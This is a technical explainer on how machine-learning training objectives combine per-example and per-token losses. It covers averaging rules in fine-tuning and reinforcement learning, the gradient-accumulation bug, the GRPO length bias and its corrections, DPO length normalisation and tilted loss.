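# How training objectives combine per-example scores into one signal

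## How many scores become one training signal

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training uses examples to search for parameter values that make the function give good outputs. In the simplest case, an example is an input paired with an output that somebody has judged correct, such as a news story with a label for whether it concerns politics, or a question with a written answer. A score for each example measures how badly the model does on it with the current parameters.

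A training set may hold billions of examples, and the parameters that score best on one example are rarely the best for all the others. For instance, one set of parameters might do better on short questions and another on long ones. To rank the two, somebody has to choose a rule that combines all the scores into one number, which training then reduces. Different rules can produce different models from the same data.

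### The per-example loss and its average

*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) introduces the standard training objective through a text classifier. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x represents the words in a document and y is +1 if the document belongs to the topic and −1 otherwise. The obvious score, 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, gives no direction for adjusting the parameters because it jumps when a prediction flips and is flat everywhere else. Practitioners replace it with a smooth function such as log(1 + exp(−hy)), where h is the model's output. This function is close to zero when h has the correct sign and a large magnitude, and it grows steadily as h moves to the wrong side.

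A number of this kind is the per-example loss: it measures how badly the model did on one training example, and lower is better. If θ stands for the parameters and ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i, the average loss over N examples is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Minimising this average is called empirical risk minimisation, "empirical" because the average covers only the examples at hand, not all the cases the model will later handle. Bottou and colleagues point out that a function can make the fewest possible errors on the training set by memorising those examples and answering arbitrarily on everything else, with no guarantee of doing well on a new document. Practitioners therefore hold some examples back for checking, and often add a term to the objective that penalises complicated models.

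A training objective involves two separate choices, the loss on each example and the aggregation, which is the rule that combines the losses. In *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022) observe that people usually choose the loss first and then average it over the examples, and that earlier surveys of loss functions assumed averaging. Some aggregates can't be split into one term per example. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure for classifiers, is one of these because it depends on how often the positive example scores higher in pairs of one positive and one negative example.

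### Weights, gradients and mini-batches

The average is one case of a more general objective in which every example has its own weight wᵢ:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Setting every weight to 1/N gives the average. A weight of zero removes the example, and doubling a weight has the same effect on the objective as adding a second copy of the example to the sum.

To lower L, an algorithm needs its gradient, written ∇L: the list that records, for each parameter, how fast L rises as that parameter increases. In a neural network the standard method for computing it is backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the network's layers. Gradient descent then moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Since the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives,

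∇L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Each example thus adds its own vector to the step. The vector points in the direction that would change that example's loss fastest, and its length is the example's weight times the size of its gradient. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) likewise treats the gradient of one example as the update that example would contribute to a language model.

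Examples with equal weights can therefore differ in influence. At the same weight, an example with a gradient ten times as large contributes ten times as much to the combined gradient. The examples with large gradients are not always the ones a practitioner would choose to give more influence. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients, which matches an observation from 2020.

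The weighted sum also covers rules whose weights change during training instead of being fixed in advance. In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) derive the weights for their tilted loss, a one-parameter family that runs from the lowest loss through the average to the highest. They find that each weight depends exponentially on the example's current loss. At the end of the family where only the highest loss counts, all the weight goes to the example that currently has it.

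Computing the gradient over a full training set at every step would cost too much, so practitioners draw a mini-batch, a small random set of examples, and treat its gradient as an estimate of the full one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after their first stage, gives some typical sizes. The 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2 used batches of 1,024 rows of up to 4,096 tokens in its first stage of training, and only 256 prompts per batch afterwards. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

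An example's contribution also depends on the other examples in the batch, whose gradients can reinforce or cancel its own. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* splits the influence of a mini-batch into one part per example. The parts add up exactly to the whole, and each part depends on the other examples present. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, so the sum is an approximation for optimisers that rescale the step afterwards.

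### Five numbers and three answers

Suppose the data are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the model is a single number θ that must represent all five. The table compares three candidate values of θ under three objectives.

| Value of θ | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | **2** | 10 |
| 2 | **16** | 3.2 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | **5** |

Each bold figure is the minimum of that objective over all values of θ, not just the three shown. Squared loss is lowest at θ = 2, the mean, and absolute loss is lowest at θ = 0, the median. The largest error is lowest at θ = 5, halfway between the extremes.

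The gradients explain why. Under squared loss, the gradient for a data point y is 2(θ − y). At θ = 2, each of the four zeros contributes +4 and the ten contributes −16, so the gradients sum to zero and θ doesn't move. The ten balances the four zeros even though all five examples have the same weight. Under absolute loss, every gradient has size 1 however far away the point is, so the four zeros outweigh the ten and θ moves to 0. If the last data point changes from 10 to 1,000, the squared-loss answer rises from 2 to 200 and the largest-error answer from 5 to 500, while the absolute-loss answer remains 0.

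Switching from squared to absolute loss changed the per-example loss but kept the average, while switching to the largest error changed the aggregation. In practice, changing the loss and changing the aggregation are partly interchangeable, because squared loss can produce all three answers if only the weights change. Equal weights give 2, no weight on the ten gives 0, and four times as much weight on the ten as on each zero gives 5.

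The right answer depends on what the ten represents, which neither the data nor the mathematics can settle. If it is a typing error, 0 is best. If the numbers are a shop's sales on five days and the owner needs a figure that gives the correct total when multiplied by five, the answer must be 2. If each number belongs to a person and the model must not serve anyone too badly, there is a case for 5. The ten is an outlier, an example whose loss is far above the rest, and outliers may be wrong, rare or just hard.

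Li and colleagues tested the first of these cases at a realistic size. They fitted linear models to predict the biological activity of chemical compounds, after replacing a share of the training targets with random values, and measured the error on clean test data. With 20% of the targets corrupted, the error was 1.87 for squared loss and 1.15 for absolute loss. Squared loss gave 1.02 when the corrupted examples were removed from the training data. At 40%, the errors were 2.83 and 1.70. At 80%, absolute loss no longer had an advantage, with an error of 4.78 against 4.74 for squared loss. Absolute loss protects against bad examples only when they are a minority. In the toy example, likewise, the median would be 10 if three of the five numbers were tens.

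### When examples compete

The three answers differ because one number cannot equal both 0 and 10. If the model also receives a marker that is 0 for the first four points and 1 for the fifth, and adds a second parameter times that marker to its output, it can output 0 for the first four points and 10 for the fifth. Every loss is then zero, and so are the average, the maximum and every weighted sum. The aggregation rule affects the final fit only when examples share parameters in such a way that lowering the loss on one raises it on another.

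*Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017) compared aggregation rules on small artificial datasets, each with 200 points in bell-shaped clusters, using a straight line to separate two classes. On one dataset every rule produced a perfect classifier, but on harder ones the results differed. Minimising the average loss misclassified points from a rare cluster near the boundary, because those errors added little to the average, while a single outlier spoiled the fit that minimised the maximum. In one case, averaging the logistic loss misclassified every point of one class, and averaging the hinge loss, which falls to zero once a point is safely on the right side, misclassified half of them. A straight line is a very limited model and the datasets were designed to cause problems, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often the rules diverge in ordinary work.

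Large language models have billions of parameters, which removes some of the competition between examples, but examples can also conflict with each other. Suppose the same prompt appears twice in a training set with two different answers, A and B, and weights w₁ and w₂. A model of any size has to divide its probability between them, and the weighted loss is lowest when A gets w₁/(w₁ + w₂). With weights of 3 and 1, that is 75%. Human preference data often contains conflicts like this, because two people can look at the same pair of answers and choose differently. Training also usually stops well before every loss reaches zero, so the weights affect which examples the model has fitted by then. Aggregation matters less when the model is flexible and the data is clean and consistent, though even a perfect fit to the training set doesn't guarantee good results on new inputs.

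### Three ways to train a language model

A language model generates text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each position. In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write the answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. The loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token in the written answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their losses are about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the mean is 1.03. The loss excludes prompt tokens because, as Lambert explains, the purpose is to learn to respond, not to predict what users will ask. Training therefore combines scores twice, first across the tokens in an answer and then across the answers in a batch.

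People often can't write the ideal response to a prompt, but they can say which of two responses they prefer. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give individual responses a score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number. Each training example is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and the usual per-example loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, which falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

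Reinforcement learning puts the scores to use. The language model in training is now the policy, a distribution over responses to a prompt. It generates several responses, and a reward model scores them, or a program does where it can check the answer, as with arithmetic. The next step is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score for the same prompt. What remains is the advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the baseline. Four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have an average of 0.25 and advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. (Some algorithms also rescale these by their spread within the group.) The policy gradient for one response is then

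A · Σₜ ∇ log π(tokenₜ)

where A is the advantage and π(tokenₜ) the probability that the policy gave to the token at position t, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A step along this gradient makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The subtraction is there to reduce noise. Lambert gives the reason it is safe: a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

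Apart from the averaging over tokens, this is the supervised fine-tuning gradient with a weight attached. The advantage takes the place of wᵢ, but it can be negative, and the model itself wrote the examples. Two widely used algorithms, GRPO and DAPO, give every token of a response the same advantage, but according to *GMTS* (2026), the tokens still contribute unequally to the update.

The size of a token's gradient depends on the probability the policy gave it. If that probability is p, the derivative of log p with respect to the model's raw score for the token is 1 − p. For the same advantage, a token at p = 0.1 therefore contributes ninety times as much as a token at p = 0.99 (0.9 versus 0.01). In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved that the gradient from one token inside the network is similarly bounded above and below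 by constant multiples of its weight times 1 − p, provided that no layer stretches or shrinks signals beyond fixed limits. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and found that updating only the tokens with probability below 0.25 moved the probabilities of the likely tokens more than updating the likely tokens directly.

Later measurements agree on the imbalance. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), tokens with probability below 0.2 produced a gradient 409% as large as the full one, and tokens above 0.8 a gradient 50% as large. (A part can exceed the whole because gradients have directions, and opposing ones cancel.)

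It is less clear whether the imbalance does harm. Yang and colleagues got better puzzle results by giving unlikely tokens less weight. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that rare, unlikely tokens account for most of the total gradient, but leaving them out of training made the model worse. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues reduced the influence of unlikely tokens without removing it. They suggest that a large influence is not necessarily a problem, and that setting equal weights is still a choice about how much influence each token has.

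### The decisions in order

Fine-tuning only on written answers involves the first three of these decisions and the last, while training on human preferences with a reward model and reinforcement learning involves all six.

1. Choose what counts once: a token, a response, or a prompt with all its responses.
2. Choose how much the highest losses count.
3. Set the example weights, and make sure that they change the trained model.
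4. Choose how to fit a reward model to human comparisons, including those with wrong labels and those on which people disagree.
5. Choose how the reward scores become advantages and then a policy update.
6. Check which examples drive the result.

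## Choosing whether tokens, responses or prompts count equally

A language model's training responses are made up of tokens, and in reinforcement learning the policy generates several responses to the same prompt. Unless all responses have the same length, a training objective can give equal weight to tokens, responses or prompts, but only to one of the three. Weighting tokens equally gives a 1,000-token response ten times the weight of a 100-token response, while weighting responses equally gives each token in the longer response a tenth of the weight of a token in the shorter one.

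### Four averaging rules

Suppose a batch contains N responses, response i has Tᵢ tokens, and ℓᵢₜ is the loss on its token at position t. Token-mean adds up all the token losses in the batch and divides by the number of tokens:

L = (1 / Σᵢ Tᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

Response-mean averages within each response and then over the responses:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

Prompt-level averaging pools the tokens of all the responses to one prompt, averages over them, and then averages over the prompts. With P prompts, and Sₚ tokens in all the responses to prompt p together, it is

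L = (1/P) Σₚ (1/Sₚ) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

where the sum over i covers only the responses to prompt p. The last rule, token-sum with a fixed divisor, adds up the token losses and divides by a constant M per response, such as the greatest length that the training run allows:

L = (1/(N·M)) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

The table applies the four rules to a batch with two prompts. Prompt A has responses of 100 and 300 tokens, prompt B has responses of 600 and 1,000 tokens, and M is 1,000. The last four columns give the total weight on each response.

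| Rule | Weight of one token | A, 100 tokens | A, 300 tokens | B, 600 tokens | B, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-mean | 1/Σᵢ Tᵢ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Response-mean | 1/(N·Tᵢ) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prompt-level | 1/(P·Sₚ) | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
| Fixed divisor | 1/(N·M) | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Under prompt-level averaging, the 300-token response outweighs the 1,000-token one because it contains most of the response tokens for its prompt. Token-mean and the fixed divisor give tokens the same relative weights within a batch, but only token-mean adjusts the weight per token to the batch's total length. If every response doubled in length, token-mean would halve the weight of each token, while the fixed divisor would leave it unchanged and produce a larger gradient. In supervised fine-tuning, prompt-level averaging and response-mean are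 usually equivalent because most prompts have one written answer.

The names of these rules vary. *ARLArena* (2026), a framework for training agents (language models that act over several steps, often with tools), calls response-mean "seq-mean-token-mean" and the fixed divisor "seq-mean-token-sum-norm". It describes token-mean and response-mean as the two rules in common use. An agent's record contains text the agent didn't write, such as tool output, and masking keeps that text out of both the sum and the count.

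*DAPO* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It calls its rule a token-level loss, but its formula divides by the number of tokens in the responses to a single prompt. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes it as prompt-level averaging.

### The gradient-accumulation error

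In supervised fine-tuning, many practitioners used a weighting rule they hadn't chosen. A large batch often doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so the training program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients, and then updates the model once. This procedure, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

Suppose two micro-batches have 900 and 100 valid tokens (those that count towards the loss) and mean losses of 1.0 and 3.0. Token-mean gives (900 × 1.0 + 100 × 3.0)/1,000 = 1.2. Averaging the two means gives 2.0, because each token in the smaller micro-batch then has a weight of 1/200, nine times the 1/1,800 weight of each token in the larger one.

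Widely used training software was averaging the means. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a report from a company that makes fine-tuning software, drew attention to the problem on 15 October 2024. It credits one developer with finding the error in 2021 and another with rediscovering it a week before the report. The error made the training loss depend on a memory setting, the micro-batch size. When Unsloth split a batch of 16 examples into micro-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, the loss was higher with more micro-batches.

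The loss curves differed because each micro-batch's loss was divided by that micro-batch's token count instead of the whole batch's. When Unsloth removed the division by token count altogether, the curves coincided. Accumulating the gradients at higher precision had made no difference, which counted against the popular theory that rounding errors were the cause.

Unsloth also found that the error changed the trained model, not just the reported loss. It trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed, and measured their distance from the adapter produced by full-batch training. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of micro-batches increased, and Unsloth attributes 0.0068 to rounding. Unsloth did not report testing whether the error made the models worse at any task.

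The report's proof that the faulty average is always higher than the correct one assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, which gives shorter sequences a higher loss per token. Without that assumption, the faulty average can be too high or too low. If the 100 tokens in the example had a mean loss of 0.5 instead of 3.0, the correct average would be 0.95 and the faulty one 0.75, so checking only for a raised loss would miss the error.

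A day later, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed the cause in the company's widely used Transformers library. By default, each model returned the mean loss of its micro-batch, and the training loop averaged those means. The corrected code sums the token losses across all the micro-batches in an update and divides by their total number of non-padding tokens.

The program needs that number before it processes the first micro-batch. The solution is to load all the micro-batches for one update in advance and count their tokens, as muellerzr (2024) explains in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*. He trained a model with 135 million parameters on a small sample of Wikipedia text, once with batches of eight and once with two micro-batches of four. After the fix, the two runs' losses agreed to about five decimal places.

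The error also affects training on several GPUs, because each GPU has only its own token count. muellerzr makes the GPUs exchange their counts, but he found the results extremely close without this step and leaves readers to decide whether the extra communication is worth the time. The gap must depend on how unevenly the tokens are split between GPUs. Together AI's *Gradient Accumulation & Token Normalization* gives an example with 900 valid tokens on one GPU and 100 on another, where averaging the GPUs' gradients, the default, brings back the ninefold difference.

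Together AI's code counts the valid tokens across all GPUs and micro-batches before it starts, scales each micro-batch's gradient by its share of the total, and adds the gradients across GPUs instead of averaging them. When a remote user decides how many micro-batches go into an update, the total isn't available in advance, so the code adds up unscaled gradients and divides them by the total just before the update, which gives the same result.

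Custom code can still reintroduce the error. Hugging Face's current documentation, *Gradient accumulation*, says that a custom loss function has to use the token count the library supplies, or the library will divide by the number of micro-batches. It also says the count must exclude the first token of each sequence, which the model never has to predict.

If half the examples are one-line answers and half are essays, token-mean puts nearly all the weight on the essays, so a team that cares equally about both tasks has good reason to prefer response-mean. That is a reason to write response-mean into the loss explicitly, because the faulty code computed it only when each micro-batch held exactly one example. With the whole batch in one micro-batch, the code computed token-mean, and in between, an example's weight depended on which other examples shared its micro-batch. Using response-mean explicitly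 also makes the batch easier to split. Each token's weight is then 1/(N·Tᵢ), so no count over the whole batch is necessary if every micro-batch holds the same number of responses.

Token-mean needs the shared count in reinforcement learning too. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, used a token-level loss that divided by the tokens in the local batch only. Its results varied slightly with the local batch size even though the effective batch size stayed the same. (Repeating one update with a different split exposes the error, a check that belongs with the other diagnostics at the end of the process.)

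### How averaging changes response length

In reinforcement learning, each token's weight also includes the advantage, which is negative when a response scores below the baseline. For example, a batch might contain two correct responses, each with an advantage of +1, and two wrong ones, each with −1. In each pair, one response has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000.

| Response | Token weight, response-mean | Token weight, token-mean |
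|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.0025 | +0.00045 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.00025 | +0.00045 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0025 | −0.00045 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.00025 | −0.00045 |

Per token, response-mean reinforces the short correct answer ten times as strongly as the long one, and penalises the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly as the short one.

The choice of weighting affects response length. Suppose the model is partway through an answer that will be wrong whatever it writes next. The next token decides whether the answer ends at 100 tokens or at 1,000, and both endings get the same negative advantage. Under response-mean, the update pushes down the probability of the token leading to the short ending ten times as hard as that of the token leading to the long one. Because the two probabilities add up to one, the long ending becomes more likely. If the answer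 is certain to be correct, the signs flip and the short ending becomes more likely. With equal token weights, the two pushes cancel on average, so neither ending becomes more likely. This cancellation is exact with a fixed divisor and nearly exact with token-mean in a large batch, where one response barely changes the total number of tokens.

Papers describe this bias in ways that seem to conflict, but they are describing different rows of the same table. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes it as a reward for longer wrong answers. "Reward" is a loose word, because response-mean still pushes every wrong answer down, but it pushes long ones down more slowly. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a harsher punishment for short wrong answers, while Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, warn of a bias towards brevity.

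How the average length changes over a whole training run is less clear. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it depends on accuracy, with responses getting shorter when most answers are correct and longer when most are wrong. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) similarly predicts that hard training questions will lengthen responses until the model can solve most of them.

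Counting the wrong answers isn't enough to establish this, because subtracting the group's average reward offsets the difference in numbers. If two of eight responses are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the two correct responses have advantages of 0.75 and the six wrong ones have advantages of −0.25. The totals are +1.5 and −1.5, and they would balance at any other accuracy too. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* similarly notes that positive and negative contributions generally balance within one step of GRPO, the standard algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt, and concludes that the bias matters little there. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that limits the size of an update by including or excluding whole responses, and so excludes many more tokens.

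If the two effects are about equally strong, response-mean should make wrong answers longer and correct answers shorter, but the average length may not change much. It could still rise, because wrong answers may have more room to grow than correct ones have to shrink. The difference in length between wrong and correct answers is then a better symptom than the average length.

Two measurements fit this account. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), the wrong answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model trained with GRPO's response-mean were much longer than its correct ones. Hard questions tend to produce both longer answers and more wrong ones, so this gap shows bias only if it is wider than under another averaging rule. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler training method that has the same bias. The version trained on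 both correct and wrong responses produced longer outputs than the one trained only on correct responses.

### Dr. GRPO and DAPO

The length bias attracted attention because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without a supervised stage first. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that some of the growth could come from GRPO's division by response length.

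They proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which uses a fixed divisor. It also drops a separate step, dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards within a group, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They compared the two algorithms on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, using competition mathematics questions and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

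Responses grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and overall accuracy was about the same. Liu, Chen and colleagues saw a similar difference in response length on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had extra training on mathematical text.

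This is good evidence that GRPO's normalisation adds useless length, but it doesn't show that averaging alone is responsible, because Dr. GRPO changes two things at once. Some of the growth in length also remained under Dr. GRPO, so the normalisation doesn't account for all of it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO builds. The PPO formula does not divide by response length, but all five implementations did. Two came from projects that had reported growing responses as a replication of DeepSeek's result. They suspect the division came from pre-training code, which packs text into blocks of a fixed length. Dividing by length is harmless there because the length is constant, but it introduces a bias when responses vary in length.

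*DAPO*, published the same month, criticizes GRPO on similar grounds and gives two reasons for a token-level loss. Under response-mean, the model learns too little from each token of a long, good solution and is penalized too little for the gibberish and repetition that often fill very long responses. In DAPO's runs, response-mean came with an unhealthy rise in both response length and entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are.

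The full system makes four changes to GRPO:

- It raises the upper limit on how far one update can increase a token's probability, so that unlikely tokens have more room to become likely.
- It replaces prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, since these have zero advantage and contribute nothing to the gradient.
- It uses the token-level loss.
- It changes the reward for over-long responses, first by ignoring those that the length limit cuts off and then by adding a penalty that grows as a response approaches the limit.

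DAPO trained a Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion parameters, using 512 prompts with 16 responses each and a limit of 20,480 tokens per response. It tested the model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 32 attempts at each question. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Ignoring the cut-off responses raised the score to 36%, then the higher probability limit raised it to 38% and the length penalty to 41%. The token-level loss brought it to 42%, and replacing the uninformative prompts brought it to 50%. DeepSeek had scored 47% with the same base model and twice as many training steps.

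A gain of one point is small, since that year's AIME had 30 questions and one point is less than a third of a question. *DAPO* reports no repeated training runs that would show whether the difference is more than chance. The paper defends the token-level loss mainly by arguing that it made training more stable and the growth in response length healthier. The gain may also have been smaller because the token-level loss was added after the system already ignored responses that had been cut off and penalised those close to the length limit. The averaging rules differ most on these responses.

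### Comparisons between base and aligned models

*Tricks or Traps?* tested many of these techniques separately in one framework, so that differences between codebases couldn't explain the results. It used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and an aligned version that had already been trained further. Each batch contained 128 prompts, with eight responses per prompt of up to 8,192 tokens each. The experiments used three training sets of 5,000 mathematics problems, ranging from school arithmetic to hard competition questions, and six test sets.

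*Tricks or Traps?* compares the averaging rules on the two 8-billion-parameter models. The base model learned faster and reached higher accuracy with the token-level loss, especially on hard problems. With the aligned model, response-mean led to faster learning and higher final accuracy in most settings. The paper suggests that an aligned model already reasons stably, so weighting tokens equally is unnecessary and may even disrupt its reasoning. It recommends token-level averaging for base models and response-mean for aligned ones.

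The result for the aligned model is less certain than the result for the base model, because further training improved the aligned models by only about 2%, which leaves little room for any technique to show a benefit. *Tricks or Traps?* reports the comparison as accuracy curves, without a table of final scores.

Khatri and colleagues compared response-mean, prompt-level averaging and token-mean over much longer runs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, after a stage of supervised fine-tuning, with 48 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. For each variant they fitted a curve to the share of held-out problems that the model solved:

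R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the amount of computation, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The fit helps distinguish a method that only learns faster from one that reaches a higher ceiling.

Prompt-level averaging had the highest ceiling, and Khatri and colleagues adopted it for their final recipe. But they concluded that the averaging rule mainly affects how efficiently a model learns and doesn't change the ceiling much. Three identical runs of the final recipe had ceilings that differed by up to 0.015 either way, so they treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. By comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in their early experiments.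 When they reversed one decision at a time in the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, most versions ended at about the same level.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict most clearly for models that have already had some fine-tuning. *Tricks or Traps?* favours response-mean for these models, while Khatri and colleagues got their best result from prompt-level averaging. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because neither difference is clearly larger than the noise. The set-ups also differed in several ways.

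One possible factor is the state of the starting model. A base model is more likely to produce long, repetitive text, so a rule that gives each of those tokens its full penalty can correct more. An aligned model's long wrong answers may be reasonable attempts that went wrong late, so penalising all of their tokens could suppress useful steps. This explanation is a guess, and *Tricks or Traps?* reports some evidence against it. As training continued on instruction-tuned models, endless repetition made up a growing share of the over-long responses. Khatri and colleagues' model is somewhere in between, because it had a short supervised stage but not the extensive training of an aligned Qwen3 model.

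The effect of the averaging rule also depends on how much response lengths vary. If all responses had the same length, the four rules would give the same gradient apart from a constant factor. Length limits ranged from 8,192 tokens in *Tricks or Traps?* to 20,480 in *DAPO*. Khatri and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning after about 12,000 tokens and made it give an answer. Interruptions and length penalties both reduce the number of extremely long responses, so the choice of averaging rule can make less difference.

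The studies also may not have compared the same rules. The token-level formula in *Tricks or Traps?* divides by the number of tokens in one prompt's responses, as DAPO's does, so it corresponds to what Khatri and colleagues call a prompt average. Their token average divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, and it had a lower ceiling in their test. Anyone following a recommendation for "token-level loss" should therefore check which tokens the code counts in the denominator.

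On the available evidence, the averaging rule has a clearer effect on length than on accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* also supports this. It compared training on correct responses with training on wrong ones, then repeated the experiments with Dr. GRPO in case the length bias had produced the result. The trends in accuracy stayed the same.

Equal token weights are the better-supported choice when training starts from a base model whose response lengths vary widely. For an aligned model, there is too little evidence to justify changing a setup that works. *What Broke & Why* recommends the Dr. GRPO correction when responses get longer without becoming more accurate, a pattern that is easier to see when correct and wrong responses are plotted separately. *λ-GRPO* (2025) argues that all fixed rules are too rigid to suit every task and proposes learning the weighting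 during training.

### Length in direct preference optimisation

The same choice arises in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage. For a response y, the measure is

d(y) = Σₜ log [π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)]

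where π(yₜ) and π_ref(yₜ) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to token t. With σ for the logistic function and β for a constant, the loss on one pair is

−log σ(β · [d(preferred) − d(rejected)])

Because d is a sum, every token in a pair has the same weight apart from its sign. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) derives this from the gradient, where one coefficient applies to every token of the preferred response and its negative applies to every token of the rejected one. The original DPO is therefore close to token-sum with a fixed divisor, and a long response has more influence than a short one.

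Suppose the preferred response has 1,000 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Raising the log-probability of each preferred token by 0.001 widens the difference between the responses' summed log-probabilities by 1.0, while lowering that of each rejected token by 0.001 widens it by only 0.1. Most of the improvement in the loss then comes from the longer response, even though the probability of each token barely changes.

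Length-normalised DPO divides d(y) by the number of tokens in y, so both changes widen the difference by 0.001. As in response-mean, each token's coefficient is divided by the length of its own response, so a token in the short rejected response weighs ten times as much as one in the long preferred response. Because per-token averages are far smaller than sums, β must be much larger to have the same effect.

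Normalisation also departs from the theory behind the original loss, which follows from an exact solution to the problem of maximising reward while staying close to the reference model. That solution contains the log-probability of the complete response, without dividing by length. Normalisation can still be worthwhile when the lengths within pairs differ greatly, particularly if the preferred response is usually the longer one and the model's responses have become longer without getting better.

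## Deciding how much the highest losses count

An example can have a high loss because its label is wrong or because it is correct but unusual. If a photograph of a dog is labeled as a cat, learning that label will make the model worse. But a correct record of a patient with a rare symptom may be more useful for training than any other example. Both can have a loss of 3.0, so a rule based on the loss alone has to treat them alike.

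Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, compare giving high losses less weight with giving them more, using artificial data in which about 10% of the points departed from the majority pattern. Less weight worked best when the task was to recover the line through the other 90%. When the task was to detect the unusual points, less weight missed about half of them, while more weight found nearly all of them but produced more false alarms. They conclude that the choice should depend on the role that high-loss examples play in the task.

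### The tilted loss

The tilted loss covers both directions with one parameter, t:

R(t) = (1/t) log [ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(t·ℓᵢ) ]

It takes the exponential of each loss (times t), averages the results, and then reverses the exponential. A positive t makes the highest losses dominate the average inside the brackets, and a negative t makes the lowest ones dominate. The ordinary average is the limit as t approaches zero. The example weights are

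wᵢ = exp(t·ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t·ℓⱼ)

Suppose four examples have losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.0.

| t | Tilted loss | Weight on the last example |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.26 | under 0.001% |
| −1 | 0.47 | 2% |
| 0 (average) | 0.90 | 25% |
| 1 | 1.78 | 85% |
| 5 | 2.72 | over 99.99% |

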